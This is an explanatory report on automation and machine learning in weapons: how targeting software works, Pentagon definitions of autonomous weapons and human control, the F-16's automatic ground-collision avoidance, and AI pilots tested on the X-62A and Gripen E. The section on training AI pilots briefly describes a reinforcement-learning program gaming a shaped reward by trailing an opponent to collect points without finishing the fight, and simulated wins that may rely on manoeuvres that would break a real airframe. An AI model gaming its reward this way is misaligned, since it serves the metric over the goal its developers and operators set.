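# AI in combat aircraft, drones, gun turrets and humanoid robots: navigation, target recognition and human control

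## How weapons use rules and learned models to navigate and find targets

Militaries have used software to steer weapons, follow moving objects and time shots since long before the present wave of AI. Engineers wrote most of that software by hand as explicit rules, models and thresholds, an approach called conventional AI or rule-based software. With machine learning, a newer method, engineers instead fit the software's behaviour to data or simulated experience. Drones have already carried some learned components into combat, while others exist only in prototypes.

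Whether a weapon uses rules or a learned model doesn't determine how much it can do without a person. A gun that uses only hand-written rules can find an incoming object and shoot at it unaided, while a drone with a modern image recogniser may be unable to attack until somebody taps a screen. Both fit the term "AI weapon", so the term is little help in working out how a weapon finds targets or how much a person controls it.

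### The chain from navigation to firing

A weapon's work consists of six functions. Navigating means working out where the weapon is and steering it to where it should go. Detecting means picking up a sign that something is there, such as a strong radar echo or a moving patch in a video. Target recognition means deciding from sensor data what kind of object it is. Tracking means following one object from one sensor reading to the next, even if its kind is unknown. Selecting a target means choosing which object to attack. Finally, releasing force means firing a shot, dropping a munition or making the final dive. Soldiers call the sequence from finding a target to striking it the "kill chain".

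The functions are easiest to tell apart where people still perform most of them. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike with a first-person-view drone, a small aircraft that a pilot flies using video from its camera. While the pilot flies, a second operator watches the sensor and electronic warfare feeds. An engineer prepares the payload, and a commander decides whether to attack. Hitting one target with one drone takes three to six people.

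Engineers can automate any one of these jobs without automating the others. Automatic target recognition and navigation assistance are already routine in Ukraine, according to CSIS, and the commander still decides whether to attack. The main reason to automate is that jamming, terrain, distance or the curve of the Earth can cut a drone's radio link, and most drones then drift off course or crash. The functions a drone needs after it loses contact (navigating, tracking an object and steering the final approach) are therefore natural ones to automate, and a designer can automate all of them while a person still chooses every target.

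### Conventional AI: predict, correct, compare, act

Much rule-based automation runs as one short loop. A civilian example is the radar on a merchant ship that warns the bridge about other vessels. Three seconds ago, the software estimated that a ferry was 4,000 metres away and closing at 10 metres per second. It therefore predicts that the ferry is now 3,970 metres away, but the new radar reading is 3,950 metres.

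Radar readings contain noise, so the software doesn't simply believe the new number. It moves its estimate part of the way from the prediction towards the reading:

new estimate = prediction + weight × (reading − prediction)

With a weight of one half, the new estimate is 3,970 + 0.5 × (3,950 − 3,970), or 3,960 metres. The same 20-metre gap slightly raises the estimate of the ferry's speed. A heavier weight would make the estimate jump with every noisy reading, while a lighter one would make it smooth but slow to follow when the ferry turns, so engineers choose a compromise.

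The software then projects the ferry's path, calculates how close the two ships will pass, and compares that distance with a limit that a person has set, such as 500 metres. If the distance is below the limit, the alarm sounds. The process repeats with the next reading.

Much of the older military automation works in roughly the same way, but instead of sounding an alarm it sends a command to a fin, an aircraft's control surfaces or a gun mount. The loop uses only positions and speeds, so it would track a barge the same way it tracks the ferry. Rule-based recognition, where it exists, often consists of more thresholds like these, which test how fast the object is moving, how high it is and whether it is coming closer.

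### Machine learning: labels and rewards

Thresholds work badly on pictures. Nobody has written rules that can identify a truck from its pixels at every angle, in every light, and under mud or a tarpaulin. Supervised learning instead uses many pictures that people have collected and labeled correctly. The classifier is a long calculation that turns a picture into a score for each label on its list, using many adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a program compares the scores with the right answer, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and moves on to the next picture. After enough rounds, the developers usually freeze the weights and test the classifier on pictures not used in training.

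The model outputs a label with a confidence score. Suppose it gives a picture raw scores of 2 for truck, 1 for bus and 0 for car. A standard formula, softmax, raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, giving 67% truck, 24% bus and 9% car.

The classifier's percentages must add up to 100 across the labels on its list, so even a haystack is scored as some mixture of truck, bus and car, occasionally with a high score for one of them. The 67% can be taken to mean that the classifier is right two times in three only if someone has checked its scores against real outcomes in similar conditions.

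When targets are rare, a larger share of a classifier's detections are wrong. If 10 of 1,000 vehicles on a road are military trucks and the rest are civilian, a classifier that gets 95% of each kind right will flag nine or ten of the trucks and about 50 of the civilian vehicles. Roughly five flags in six will be wrong. An operator told only that the system is "95% accurate" would expect far fewer errors among the flagged vehicles.

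Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, without labelled answers. The program acts, usually in a simulator, and receives a number called a reward. To teach it level flight, a developer might give one point for each second the simulated aircraft stays near a set height and subtract many points for a crash. The program's actions are close to random at first, but training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. Over a very large number of simulated flights, this produces a workable policy, which is a mapping from each situation to an action. Simulators suit this method because crashes do no damage and flights can run faster than real time. Developers of AI pilots also have the program fight copies of itself.

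The weakness of reinforcement learning is that the policy learns only from the reward and simulator the developer created. If the reward leaves out something important, or the simulated air behaves differently from real air, the policy will still have the resulting flaws when it controls a real aircraft.

These learned components are much narrower than the chatbots most people now associate with AI. As of April 2026, the Pentagon was not publicly known to have put Anthropic's Claude or any other frontier model inside an autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to allow that use, saying such models were not yet reliable enough.

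Most weapons that contain a learned component also contain many hand-written rules. For example, a classifier may label the target while a rule-based loop like the one in a ship's radar tracks it. Another rule may set how high the classifier's confidence score must be before a box appears on the operator's screen.

### How each goes wrong

If the ship's alarm doesn't sound when a ferry passes at 510 metres, an engineer can open the code, find the 500-metre limit and explain why. The fault will recur under the same conditions until someone changes that line. Real programs are harder to diagnose because thousands of rules can interact, and rules also fail in situations their writers never imagined. Tracing one bad outcome may take months, but the cause can still be found in the code.

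A learned model has no written rules to read. Its weights are a huge table of numbers, and no single number stands for "truck". If every training picture was taken in summer, the classifier may do poorly in snow. If nearly all the trucks in those pictures were on roads, it may rely partly on the road to label a truck, which people can discover only by testing or using the model. The confidence score is a poor warning because it can stay high on a scene quite unlike the training data. These weaknesses are a particular problem in war because the enemy is trying to change the scene.

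The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, lists causes of failure ranging from coding errors to decoys, jamming and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. Before senior officials approve an autonomous weapon for use, they must verify that someone is monitoring its surroundings and data inputs for changes, and that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. The department wants to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job.

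*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office, the watchdog that works for Congress. Officials acknowledged that Pentagon AI projects, including some for target recognition, do not always keep closely to the department's own AI guidelines. The Pentagon's office for operational testing also faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The cut would be considerably worse for learned software than for rule-based software, because testing is the main way to find faults in learned software.

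### What Directive 3000.09 counts as autonomous

Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, once switched on, it can "select and engage targets" (choose targets and use the weapon against them) without further input from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Neither definition mentions machine learning. CSIS calls the test "functional, not physical" because it depends on whether the operator or the weapon selects the targets, regardless of the technology inside the weapon.

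The Department of Defense allows a semi-autonomous weapon to acquire, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, prioritize the ones the operator selects, time the shot and home in at the end. For example, software might find six vehicles and draw a labelled box around each on a screen. The operator taps four of them, and the software decides the order of attack, when to fire and the path to each vehicle. This weapon is still semi-autonomous, even though the operator's only part in the targeting was choosing the four vehicles.

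Missiles that lock on to a target only after launch also count as semi-autonomous, but this depends on the crew's launch procedures. These must make it very likely that, when the seeker switches on, the only targets within its reach are ones the operator selected. The same missile does not meet this condition if the crew fires it into an area where nobody has selected a target.

The phrase "specific target group" also matters a great deal. It covers a particular formation of enemy tanks or a particular flight of aircraft, but not every tank of a given model. CSIS accepts the functional test but wants the department to apply it openly to the software that assigns targets to many weapons at once. This proposal has some merit, because if a program at headquarters picks the target and a munition only flies to the coordinates, someone who inspects the munition alone will find nothing autonomous.

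Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a harder case. A brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered for cover by the time the drones arrive. The directive is unclear on whether the swarm may then hunt for individual tanks presumed to have belonged to the formation. The operator who approved the original group as a target never saw the scene where the drones would choose which tanks to attack.

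At the Pentagon, three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and senior officials must approve them again before use, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive this review when the military need is urgent. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, crewed platforms or deployed uncrewed vehicles against equipment, not people. The Pentagon's directive doesn't ban any of these categories.

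### In the loop and on the loop

Most public debate uses different terms. A human is *in the loop* if they must approve each engagement, and *on the loop* if the machine proceeds unless they stop it. The Congressional Research Service matches these terms to the directive's classes and adds *out of the loop* for full autonomy.

| Class in Directive 3000.09 | Usual phrase | What selects the target | What a person can do after activation |
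|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Human in the loop | The operator | Select targets; whether an attack can still be called off depends on the weapon |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Human on the loop | The weapon | Step in and end the engagement |
| Autonomous, without supervision | Human out of the loop | The weapon | Nothing that the definition guarantees |

The fit is only rough, because an operator who selects a group of tanks has not approved an attack on each one, yet the weapon is still semi-autonomous. Being in the loop also does not guarantee that a person can call off an attack. Someone who fires a homing missile has chosen the target but may be unable to recall the missile.

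The same machine can also fit two rows of the table. The US company Anduril marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop. But according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, cited by Just Security, the operator had to make the final decision on each target, which puts a human in the loop. The difference lay in how people chose to operate the drone, so a weapon's classification depends on its settings and orders and can change even if the hardware stays the same.

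US policy does not require a human in the loop. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service, a person can meet this standard by assessing the situation and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates autonomously. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, discussing the 2012 version, noted that the phrase "human in the loop" appeared nowhere in Pentagon policy. Yet in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official maintains that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". That is wrong in the ordinary sense of the phrase, though the official may have meant only that somebody always decides to launch.

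The wording may change soon or may have changed already. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered that the directive be updated within 90 days, by 3 September, and reviewed every year after that. On 24 July, Just Security described the update as still pending. No reissued text has turned up since, so the definitions above are from the January 2023 version. A 2023 law requires the secretary of defense to notify Congress's defence committees of any change within 30 days.

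In June 2026 the US Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. The Arms Control Association notes that the phrase has never had a clear definition. The draft tries to make it more specific, for instance by requiring a means of intervention and records of the data and logic behind target selection. The logic is easy to record for a rule that compares a speed with a limit, but it is much less clear what would count as the "logic" of a learned classifier.

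### Status, and three questions for each case

Claims about whether a weapon "exists" or "works" often blur the differences between being in service, used in combat and on trial. A weapon is *in service* when a force has made it available for real operations. This follows the directive's definition of fielding, which excludes tests, exercises and experiments but includes a prototype that a unit takes on operations. A weapon has been *used in combat* when somebody has employed it against an enemy. For an automated function to count, that function itself must have been used, because a drone that can pick its own targets may have fought only under manual control. A weapon is *on trial* when it has appeared only in tests, exercises or experiments, even if those involved live ammunition.

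Even careful writers contradict themselves about whether fully autonomous drones have been fielded. CSIS states that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy aboard a drone, though Russia has come closest, but later in the same analysis it states that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine".

Each of the nine cases ends with three questions. Who or what selects the target? What information does the person have when deciding: a live picture, a labelled box, or only the knowledge that a certain area probably holds enemy equipment? How long does the person have to stop the weapon once there is something to object to? The answers help in judging whether there is meaningful human control, a contested standard that requires people to have enough knowledge, time and authority to govern a use of force. The standard's history is also disputed.

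## Automatic ground-collision avoidance in the F-16 and F-35

Some US fighters carry the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), rule-based software that takes control from the pilot only when the jet is about to hit the ground. It flies the aircraft for a few seconds, then returns control to the pilot. It has been in service since 2014.

Automatic ground-collision avoidance is designed to prevent "controlled flight into terrain", in which a working aircraft hits the ground because the pilot doesn't notice the danger or can't respond. A hard turn can drain blood from a pilot's brain and cause a blackout. In cloud, a pilot can believe the jet is level while it is upside down and diving. Such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Air Force statistics cited in *Auto GCAS*, a page by Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system.

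The Air Force tried warnings first. Amy Burns, who managed the programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told Air Force Magazine that the F-16 had received six different warning systems and that the accident rate per flight hour hadn't changed. Pilots who had lost consciousness couldn't respond to the alarms, and others often found that the alarms came too early, so they ignored them or switched them off.

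### From stored map to pull-up

Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital map of ground heights. In flight, the software locates the jet on the map using GPS and inertial navigation, which works out position from the aircraft's own measured movements. It then scans the map ahead of the jet and keeps the highest point at each distance, which gives a side-on outline of the terrain. Auto GCAS adds no sensor to measure the actual ground, so an error in the map or the position causes an error in the outline.

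The software continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now. *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project* (Skoog, 2009), a briefing by NASA's project manager, divides this path into a short delay, a roll to wings level with a 5 g pull, and a straight climb. The prediction allows for the aircraft's mass, what it is carrying and how much thrust it has. Most published designs rely on such predictions, which require a lot of computing, according to *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025).

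The software does not intervene while the predicted path clears the outline with some allowance for error. When the path is about to touch the outline, it commands the recovery. The loop in the ship's radar is similar, except that the radar software predicts where the ferry will go, while Auto GCAS predicts where the jet could still go if it started to escape immediately.

The autopilot then rolls the jet upright, pulls up at 5 g and returns control once the jet is on a safe path. Two chevrons on the head-up display (the glass screen in front of the pilot) give the pilot some notice by moving together as the danger grows, and a warning sounds. A conscious pilot can pull harder than the autopilot. The first pilot the system saved pulled 7 g and levelled out well above the height the autopilot alone would have reached. Pilots can override a recovery or turn the whole system off.

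This logic does not require a human in the cockpit. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes related automatic limits on a test F-16 that AI pilots also fly.

### How much height a recovery needs

A jet flying at 250 metres per second in a 30-degree dive loses height at 250 × sin 30°, or 125 metres per second. If its wings are banked and rolling them level takes one second, the jet loses 125 metres during the roll.

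The pull-up then bends the flight path into part of a circle. At 5 g the wings produce a force of five times the jet's weight. Roughly one of those five cancels gravity, which leaves 4 g, or about 39 metres per second squared, to curve the path upwards. The radius of the circle is the speed squared divided by that acceleration:

radius = 250² ÷ 39 ≈ 1,600 metres

height lost = radius × (1 − cos 30°) ≈ 1,600 × 0.134 ≈ 215 metres

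The roll and pull-up together take a little over four seconds and use about 340 metres of altitude, so a jet that starts its recovery below that height will hit the ground.

The calculation assumes flat ground, constant speed, a pull-up that reaches 5 g instantly and a roll that ends before the pull-up begins. It also treats gravity as acting fully against the pull-up throughout, which slightly overstates the height lost, because in a dive part of gravity acts along the flight path. It leaves out control delay and any margin for map errors.

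The same calculation shows why a fixed warning height works badly. Recovering from a 10-degree dive takes only about 70 metres of height, while a 60-degree dive takes about 1,000. An alarm set at 340 metres would sound more than six seconds early in the shallow dive and much too late in the steep one. The designers therefore measured how many seconds the aircraft could delay its recovery and still clear the ground.

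Burns said that pilots in test flights didn't want to go below about 1.5 seconds, presumably meaning 1.5 seconds before the last possible recovery. Air Force Magazine takes the figure as time to impact, but by then the jet in the example would be only about 190 metres up, too low to recover. In the 30-degree dive, a careful pilot would pull up at about 530 metres. The software waits until less than a second is left before the last possible recovery, so with half a second left it would act at about 400 metres. An alert pilot should nearly always have pulled up by then.

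### Why preventing the crash came third

The engineers ranked their requirements, and saving the aircraft came last:

1. Do no harm. The system must not make the jet lose controlled flight, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or put either in danger.
2. Do not impede the pilot. It must stay out of the way during low-level flight, ground attack, air combat and close formation.
3. Avoid collision with the ground.

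A fighter spends much of its time flying in ways that resemble the start of a crash, so the software could pull up when there is no danger. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a fleet has one genuine impending collision in every 100,000 flying hours and the software wrongly pulls up once in every 1,000. Pilots would experience 100 false pull-ups for every necessary one, just as most of a classifier's detections are wrong when targets are rare. Each false pull-up would wrench the jet upwards at 5 g, perhaps in the middle of an attack or beside another aircraft. Pilots would switch the system off and lose its protection.

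Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, interviewed 15 test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base in California and found that their trust depended most on the system avoiding false alarms. To find out what pilots would consider a false alarm, the developers had them fly at terrain, pull out at their own comfort limit and rate their anxiety. The software had to act between that limit and the last possible recovery, a gap called the "nuisance budget". The pilots also liked the chevrons and the use of a manoeuvre they knew from training. The study was small, its participants already knew the system well, and Skoog, the project's manager, was a co-author. However, its finding about false alarms is consistent with the history of the six ignored warning systems.

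The researchers also worried that pilots would trust the system too much. Pilots who believe the software will always save them may fly more aggressively, perhaps using the chevrons to judge how low they can go. The system's expected benefit is based on the assumption that pilots fly as they did before they had it.

The ranking also determines what the software should do when its data are doubtful. According to Skoog's briefing, the system should manoeuvre only if there is reasonable certainty that doing so won't make matters worse. The system continually checks the integrity of its inputs. If the position data are unreliable, a pull-up could come at the wrong moment, so the software should do nothing. Some crashes will therefore happen that a system with a lower threshold for intervening might have prevented.

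### Fielding and saves

Auto GCAS was fully functional by the early 1990s, long before the Air Force adopted it, and in 1995 it prevented the loss of the F-16 that was testing it. But the Air Force halted the programme because of accident data that, according to Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, turned out to be unusable. Pete Mapes, an Air Force pilot and physician, reviewed the data in 2003 and found that the study listed accidents without the flying hours needed to calculate rates. Once he added the hours, he found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too late or were incapacitated, rather than because of combat or mechanical failure.

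A second round of testing ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure. The last flight went low through Death Valley and the canyons of the Sierra Nevada to look for what Wright-Patterson Air Force Base called "nuisance fly-ups".

| Aircraft | Status of automatic ground-collision avoidance |
|---|---|
| F-16 Block 40/50 (newer jets with digital flight computers) | In service since September 2014; on more than 600 aircraft by 2016 |
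| F-16 Block 30 (older jets with analogue computers) | Needed extra hardware; Lockheed Martin expected fielding in 2020 |
| F-22 | In service with a simpler version that uses a preset minimum altitude instead of a terrain scan |
| F-35 | In service since 2019, about five years ahead of an earlier plan |
| F/A-18E/F Super Hornet and EA-18G Growler | Navy preparing to install it |

Other air forces are still adopting the system. On 2 December 2026, NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reported that Israel's F-16s would receive it soon.

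The best-documented save is that of a foreign student pilot training in the United States in May 2016. He blacked out in a turn of more than 8 g, and his F-16 fell from above 4,800 metres to below 1,350 within seconds. His instructor, Major Luke O'Sullivan, repeatedly radioed "Two recover" from another jet. With less than four seconds left before impact, the student's aircraft rolled upright and pulled up. According to Lockheed Martin, he regained consciousness during the recovery and added to the pull himself. O'Sullivan couldn't tell whether the student or the software had saved the jet until they checked the head-up display recording after landing.

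Official counts of the aircraft and pilots saved by the system differ. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* listed 11 aircraft and 12 pilots in December 2025, while Lockheed Martin's page listed 12 F-16s and 13 pilots in August 2026. The laboratory's figure looks out of date, because the Air Force had credited the system with saving 12 F-16s and three F-22s in 2022, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025). Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* explains that the Air Force Safety Center counts F-22 incidents in 2016, 2020 and 2021 as saves, while Lockheed Martin accepts only the one in 2020. Counting a save requires judging that the pilot would otherwise have crashed, which is easier when the pilot was unconscious.

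Auto GCAS has saved 12 F-16s and 13 pilots, according to what is probably the safest count. That is already more than the ten lives the Air Force once expected it to save over the F-16's remaining service. The laboratory also states that the system can prevent 98% of fatal F-16 crashes of this type, but that number is a design goal based on past accidents, not a measure of performance in service.

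### Crashes it did not prevent

In November and December 2014, while the Air Force was beginning to install Auto GCAS, two F-16 pilots became disoriented and died, one flying into the Gulf of Mexico and the other into the ground near a base in the Middle East. Soon afterwards, the system saved a pilot who had known them both. He wrote to the developers that installing it earlier might have prevented both crashes.

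In other accidents, the aircraft lost equipment that Auto GCAS needs. The software compares the aircraft's flight path with a map, so it cannot work without a reliable position. An F-16 that crashed in South Korea in May 2023 suffered a partial electrical failure 11 seconds after take-off. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that within half a minute it had begun to lose essential systems, including inertial navigation and Auto GCAS. Investigators never found the cause of the power loss. That December, the combined GPS and inertial unit failed on another F-16 in bad weather off the Korean coast, and the pilot ejected safely. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-16 Navigation System Failure in Bad Weather Led to Crash off Korea* (2024) reports that the backup also failed.

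This dependence is a problem because a navigation failure can also help disorient the pilot. In December 2020, an F-16 pilot over Michigan had lost GPS and was realigning his navigation system in flight when he entered bad weather and lost sight of his wingman. He never regained control and died in the crash. The U.S. Air Force accident board (2021) blamed the crash on his failure to recover from spatial disorientation. Whether or not Auto GCAS was available on that jet, a pilot in his position needs automatic help when the data it relies on are least reliable.

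The terrain map also doesn't show other aircraft, so a pull-up that avoids a hillside could in principle cause a mid-air collision. Engineers developed a separate system to prevent mid-air collisions, in which jets on training flights exchange data to coordinate their avoidance maneuvers. They then worked on combining the two systems.

### Who decides, with what information, and how fast

Auto GCAS does not select targets or release weapons. It determines when to take over from the pilot, using rules that people wrote and tested in advance. The closest it comes to a decision about force is interrupting an attack, as in its first save, when it pulled a pilot out of a steep dive during a strafing attack.

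An alert pilot has the view outside, the chevrons and the warning sound. An unconscious pilot has no information at all.

The pilot can watch the chevrons move together before the software acts, and can override it during the few seconds it takes to recover. In weapons terminology, the human is on the loop. But the override doesn't help the pilots who most need the system, and requiring them to approve each pull-up would kill them.

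Few people now object to the software taking control from the pilot for a few seconds, though pilots' acceptance was a worry during development. The software has one task, its success is easy to define, and the pilot wants the same outcome as the people who wrote its rules. Recent political pressure has been to put the system on more aircraft. In the House version of the 2026 defence policy bill, lawmakers required the Navy to set out how it would acquire the system for the Super Hornet and Growler, whose existing software only warns the crew. By September 2026, Aviation Week was reporting that installation would begin.

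## AI pilots in test fighters: the X-62A and the Gripen E

Auto GCAS flies a jet for a few seconds under rules that people wrote. An AI pilot is a machine-learning program that flies the jet through a whole fight and makes the tactical choices. Since December 2022, such programs have flown full-size fighters, including the X-62A, a heavily modified two-seat F-16 at the US Air Force Test Pilot School in California, and the Gripen E, the newest fighter from the Swedish company Saab. These programs are still being tested. They have flown with a human pilot in the cockpit and fought with simulated weapons.

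### How an AI pilot learns to fight

AI pilots learn mainly by reinforcement learning in a simulator. At each moment the program receives the state, a list of numbers giving its own jet's height, speed, bank and fuel, plus any data it has on the other jet's position and movement. It turns the state into an action, such as a stick and throttle setting. The simulator then calculates both jets' positions a fraction of a second later and returns a new state. When the fight ends, the program gets a reward, such as one point for a win and none for a loss.

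A three-minute fight with ten actions a second contains 1,800 actions and only one result, so nothing marks the turn that won it. Training gets round this by sheer volume. Suppose that in one kind of situation the program turns left half the time and right half the time. Over many thousands of fights, it wins 55% after turning left and 45% after turning right, an average of 50%. Training then adjusts its preference for each action:

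change in preference = step size × (result after that action − average result)

The result for left is 0.05 above the average and the result for right is 0.05 below it, so left becomes slightly more likely, and the next batch of fights uses the updated probabilities. Developers can speed up learning by adding small rewards during the fight, for example for getting behind the opponent. However, the program may then learn to stay behind the opponent collecting points and never finish the fight.

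The program also needs an opponent to train against. If that opponent always flew the same way, the program would learn little beyond how to beat it. In self-play, the program fights copies of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. But the copies fly in similar ways, and if none of them uses a particular unusual manoeuvre, the program gets no practice against it. A human pilot who uses that manoeuvre may then win easily. Keeping older versions of the program as extra opponents helps somewhat.

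The X-62A's programs learned from "billions" of simulations, not from reports of human pilots' fights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. The German defence company Helsing trained Centaur, the AI pilot that flew the Gripen E, by self-play. Antoine Bordes, Helsing's vice president for AI, estimated that the version in the jet had flown the equivalent of 50 pilot-years in a few hours (Felstead, 2025, *Saab achieves a first, flying a Gripen E with Helsing's Centaur AI*). If a pilot flies 200 hours a year, that is 10,000 hours. Completing them in five hours means simulating 2,000 hours of flight every hour, which developers normally do by running many simulated fights at once.

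### From the simulator to a real jet

All of this experience comes from a simulator, and a real jet behaves differently. The X-62A's programs consistently beat human pilots in simulation, but the simulation had no rules on how "not to break the airplane" by overloading its structure, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports. The team added those limits before the live flights. Without a penalty for breaking the wings, a program may well learn turns that would break them, so some of the simulated wins may have depended on turns a real F-16 could not survive.

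Most differences are smaller. A jet gets lighter as it burns fuel, its sensors are noisy and its data arrive late. During a delay of just a fifth of a second, two jets closing at a combined 500 metres per second get 100 metres nearer, so a program trained on instant data would react to a position the opponent had already left.

One common remedy is to train the program in many slightly different simulators, with random delays, winds and weights, so that it can't depend on any one of them being right. This only covers errors in the conditions that engineers thought to vary. They find the rest in flight, then correct the simulator or the program and fly again.

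### Limits around the learned program

Nobody can check a learned program by reading its weights, so engineers put rule-based software between it and the controls. This software predicts what each command from the learned program would do and compares the prediction with fixed limits. The software then passes the command on, reduces it or replaces it with an escape manoeuvre. For example, if the learned program commands 8 g and the limit is 7 g, the software reduces the command to 7 g.

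The X-62A team also trained and tested the programs themselves to comply with a set of requirements. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* lists these requirements, which included staying within the jet's flight limits, avoiding the ground and other aircraft, following combat training rules, and respecting weapons engagement zones and "clear avenues of fire". Training makes violations less likely, and the outer layer is meant to stop those that still occur. It makes sense to run that layer during training too, because otherwise the aircraft would respond differently from what the program was trained on whenever it got near a limit.

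Saab designed the Gripen E to keep flight-critical software separate from mission software, which engineers can update quickly. Centaur, the AI pilot, runs with the mission software, so a bad update to Centaur should not affect the software that keeps the jet flying.

Rules like these work for things people can measure and write down, such as load on the airframe, altitude, distance to another aircraft and the edge of a test area. They are much less useful for judging whether a distant aircraft is an enemy.

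The last safeguard is a human pilot who can switch the program off. That pilot has to notice the problem first, and may have very little time to do so in close combat.

### Air Combat Evolution, 2019 to 2023

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began the Air Combat Evolution programme in 2019. It chose dogfighting, or combat within visual range, as a hard test problem. Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, said that seeing the programme as being about dogfights "misses the point", since the lessons were meant for any task an autonomous aircraft might get. DARPA also wanted to know when pilots would trust the software to handle the close fight while they managed the wider battle from the cockpit. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes how test pilots flew in training jets at the University of Iowa while cockpit sensors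 recorded their physical responses, which gave researchers clues about how much the pilots trusted the software.

The programme's best-known early event was the AlphaDogfight Trials of August 2020. AI programs fought each other in simulated F-16s, and the winner then beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator. DARPA had planned to test smaller aircraft next but went straight to a full-size jet, which it estimates saved a year or more.

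In early December 2022, AI programs from EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory flew the X-62A. The jet suited these tests because engineers can program it to handle like other aircraft. The opponents were still simulated. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, DARPA's programme manager, reported no major issues. He reported "some differences" from the simulator results but had expected them.

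Engineers then loaded new versions of the software from laptops beside the aircraft, and sometimes after take-off. The two pilots on board switched between programs to compare them. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 test flights.

In September 2023, the X-62A fought human-piloted F-16s over Edwards Air Force Base. The AI-flown jet began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacking ones and then met its opponents nose to nose, coming within 2,000 feet (about 610 metres) at 1,200 miles per hour. That figure is presumably the jets' closing speed, because a single F-16 would not dogfight that fast. Air & Space Forces Magazine's "Mach 2" is probably a loose version of the same figure. At that speed, two jets on a collision course would cover the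 last 2,000 feet in just over a second.

The 21 flights almost certainly include these dogfights, because the Pentagon dated the flights from December 2022 to September 2023, the month of the dogfights. Kohler's article, the Air Force's own release from Edwards, also gives 21 as the total right after describing the dogfights. Air & Space Forces Magazine, however, puts all 21 flights before the dogfights.

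The Pentagon did not release the outcomes, and Hefron declined to give them, citing classification. In December 2023 Frank Kendall, then the Air Force secretary, described a DARPA briefing on crewed against uncrewed combat and said that "the AI wins routinely with the way they structured the test". It isn't clear whether he meant the flights or simulations, and "the way they structured the test" could refer to many things. He attributed the advantage to reaction time, which he put at a few tenths of a second for the best pilots and a microsecond for the software. At 250 metres per second, a jet covers 75 metres in three-tenths of a second. The gain is smaller than Kendall's comparison suggests, because the aircraft takes far longer than a microsecond to respond to a command.

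The public safety record was good. The safety pilots never had to switch the program off during the dogfights, and Hefron said the same of the earlier flights. But 21 flights is a small sample. If a program had to be switched off on one flight in ten, it would still have about an 11% chance of completing 21 flights without being switched off. This calculation also assumes the flights were alike, but the software kept changing between them.

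### The X-62A and VENOM since the dogfights

In May 2024, Kendall rode in the X-62A while an AI pilot flew it at more than 550 miles per hour in pursuit of a crewed jet (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*). He has said the programme's success contributed to his decision to go ahead with the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, the uncrewed jets the Air Force wants to fly alongside its crewed fighters.

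The X-62A has since begun an upgrade that adds combat sensors. In April 2026, an AI pilot used one of them, an infrared pod that finds aircraft by their heat, to intercept a T-38 training jet. The AI pilot made 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed*. D'Urso (2026) noted in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* that the Air Force revealed the tests only in August.

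This was a useful step towards combat, because live sensor readings are noisy and can drop out. An intercept here meant manoeuvring into a tactical position against the T-38. The T-38 was supplied for the purpose, so the task was much smaller than finding the one hostile aircraft among several.

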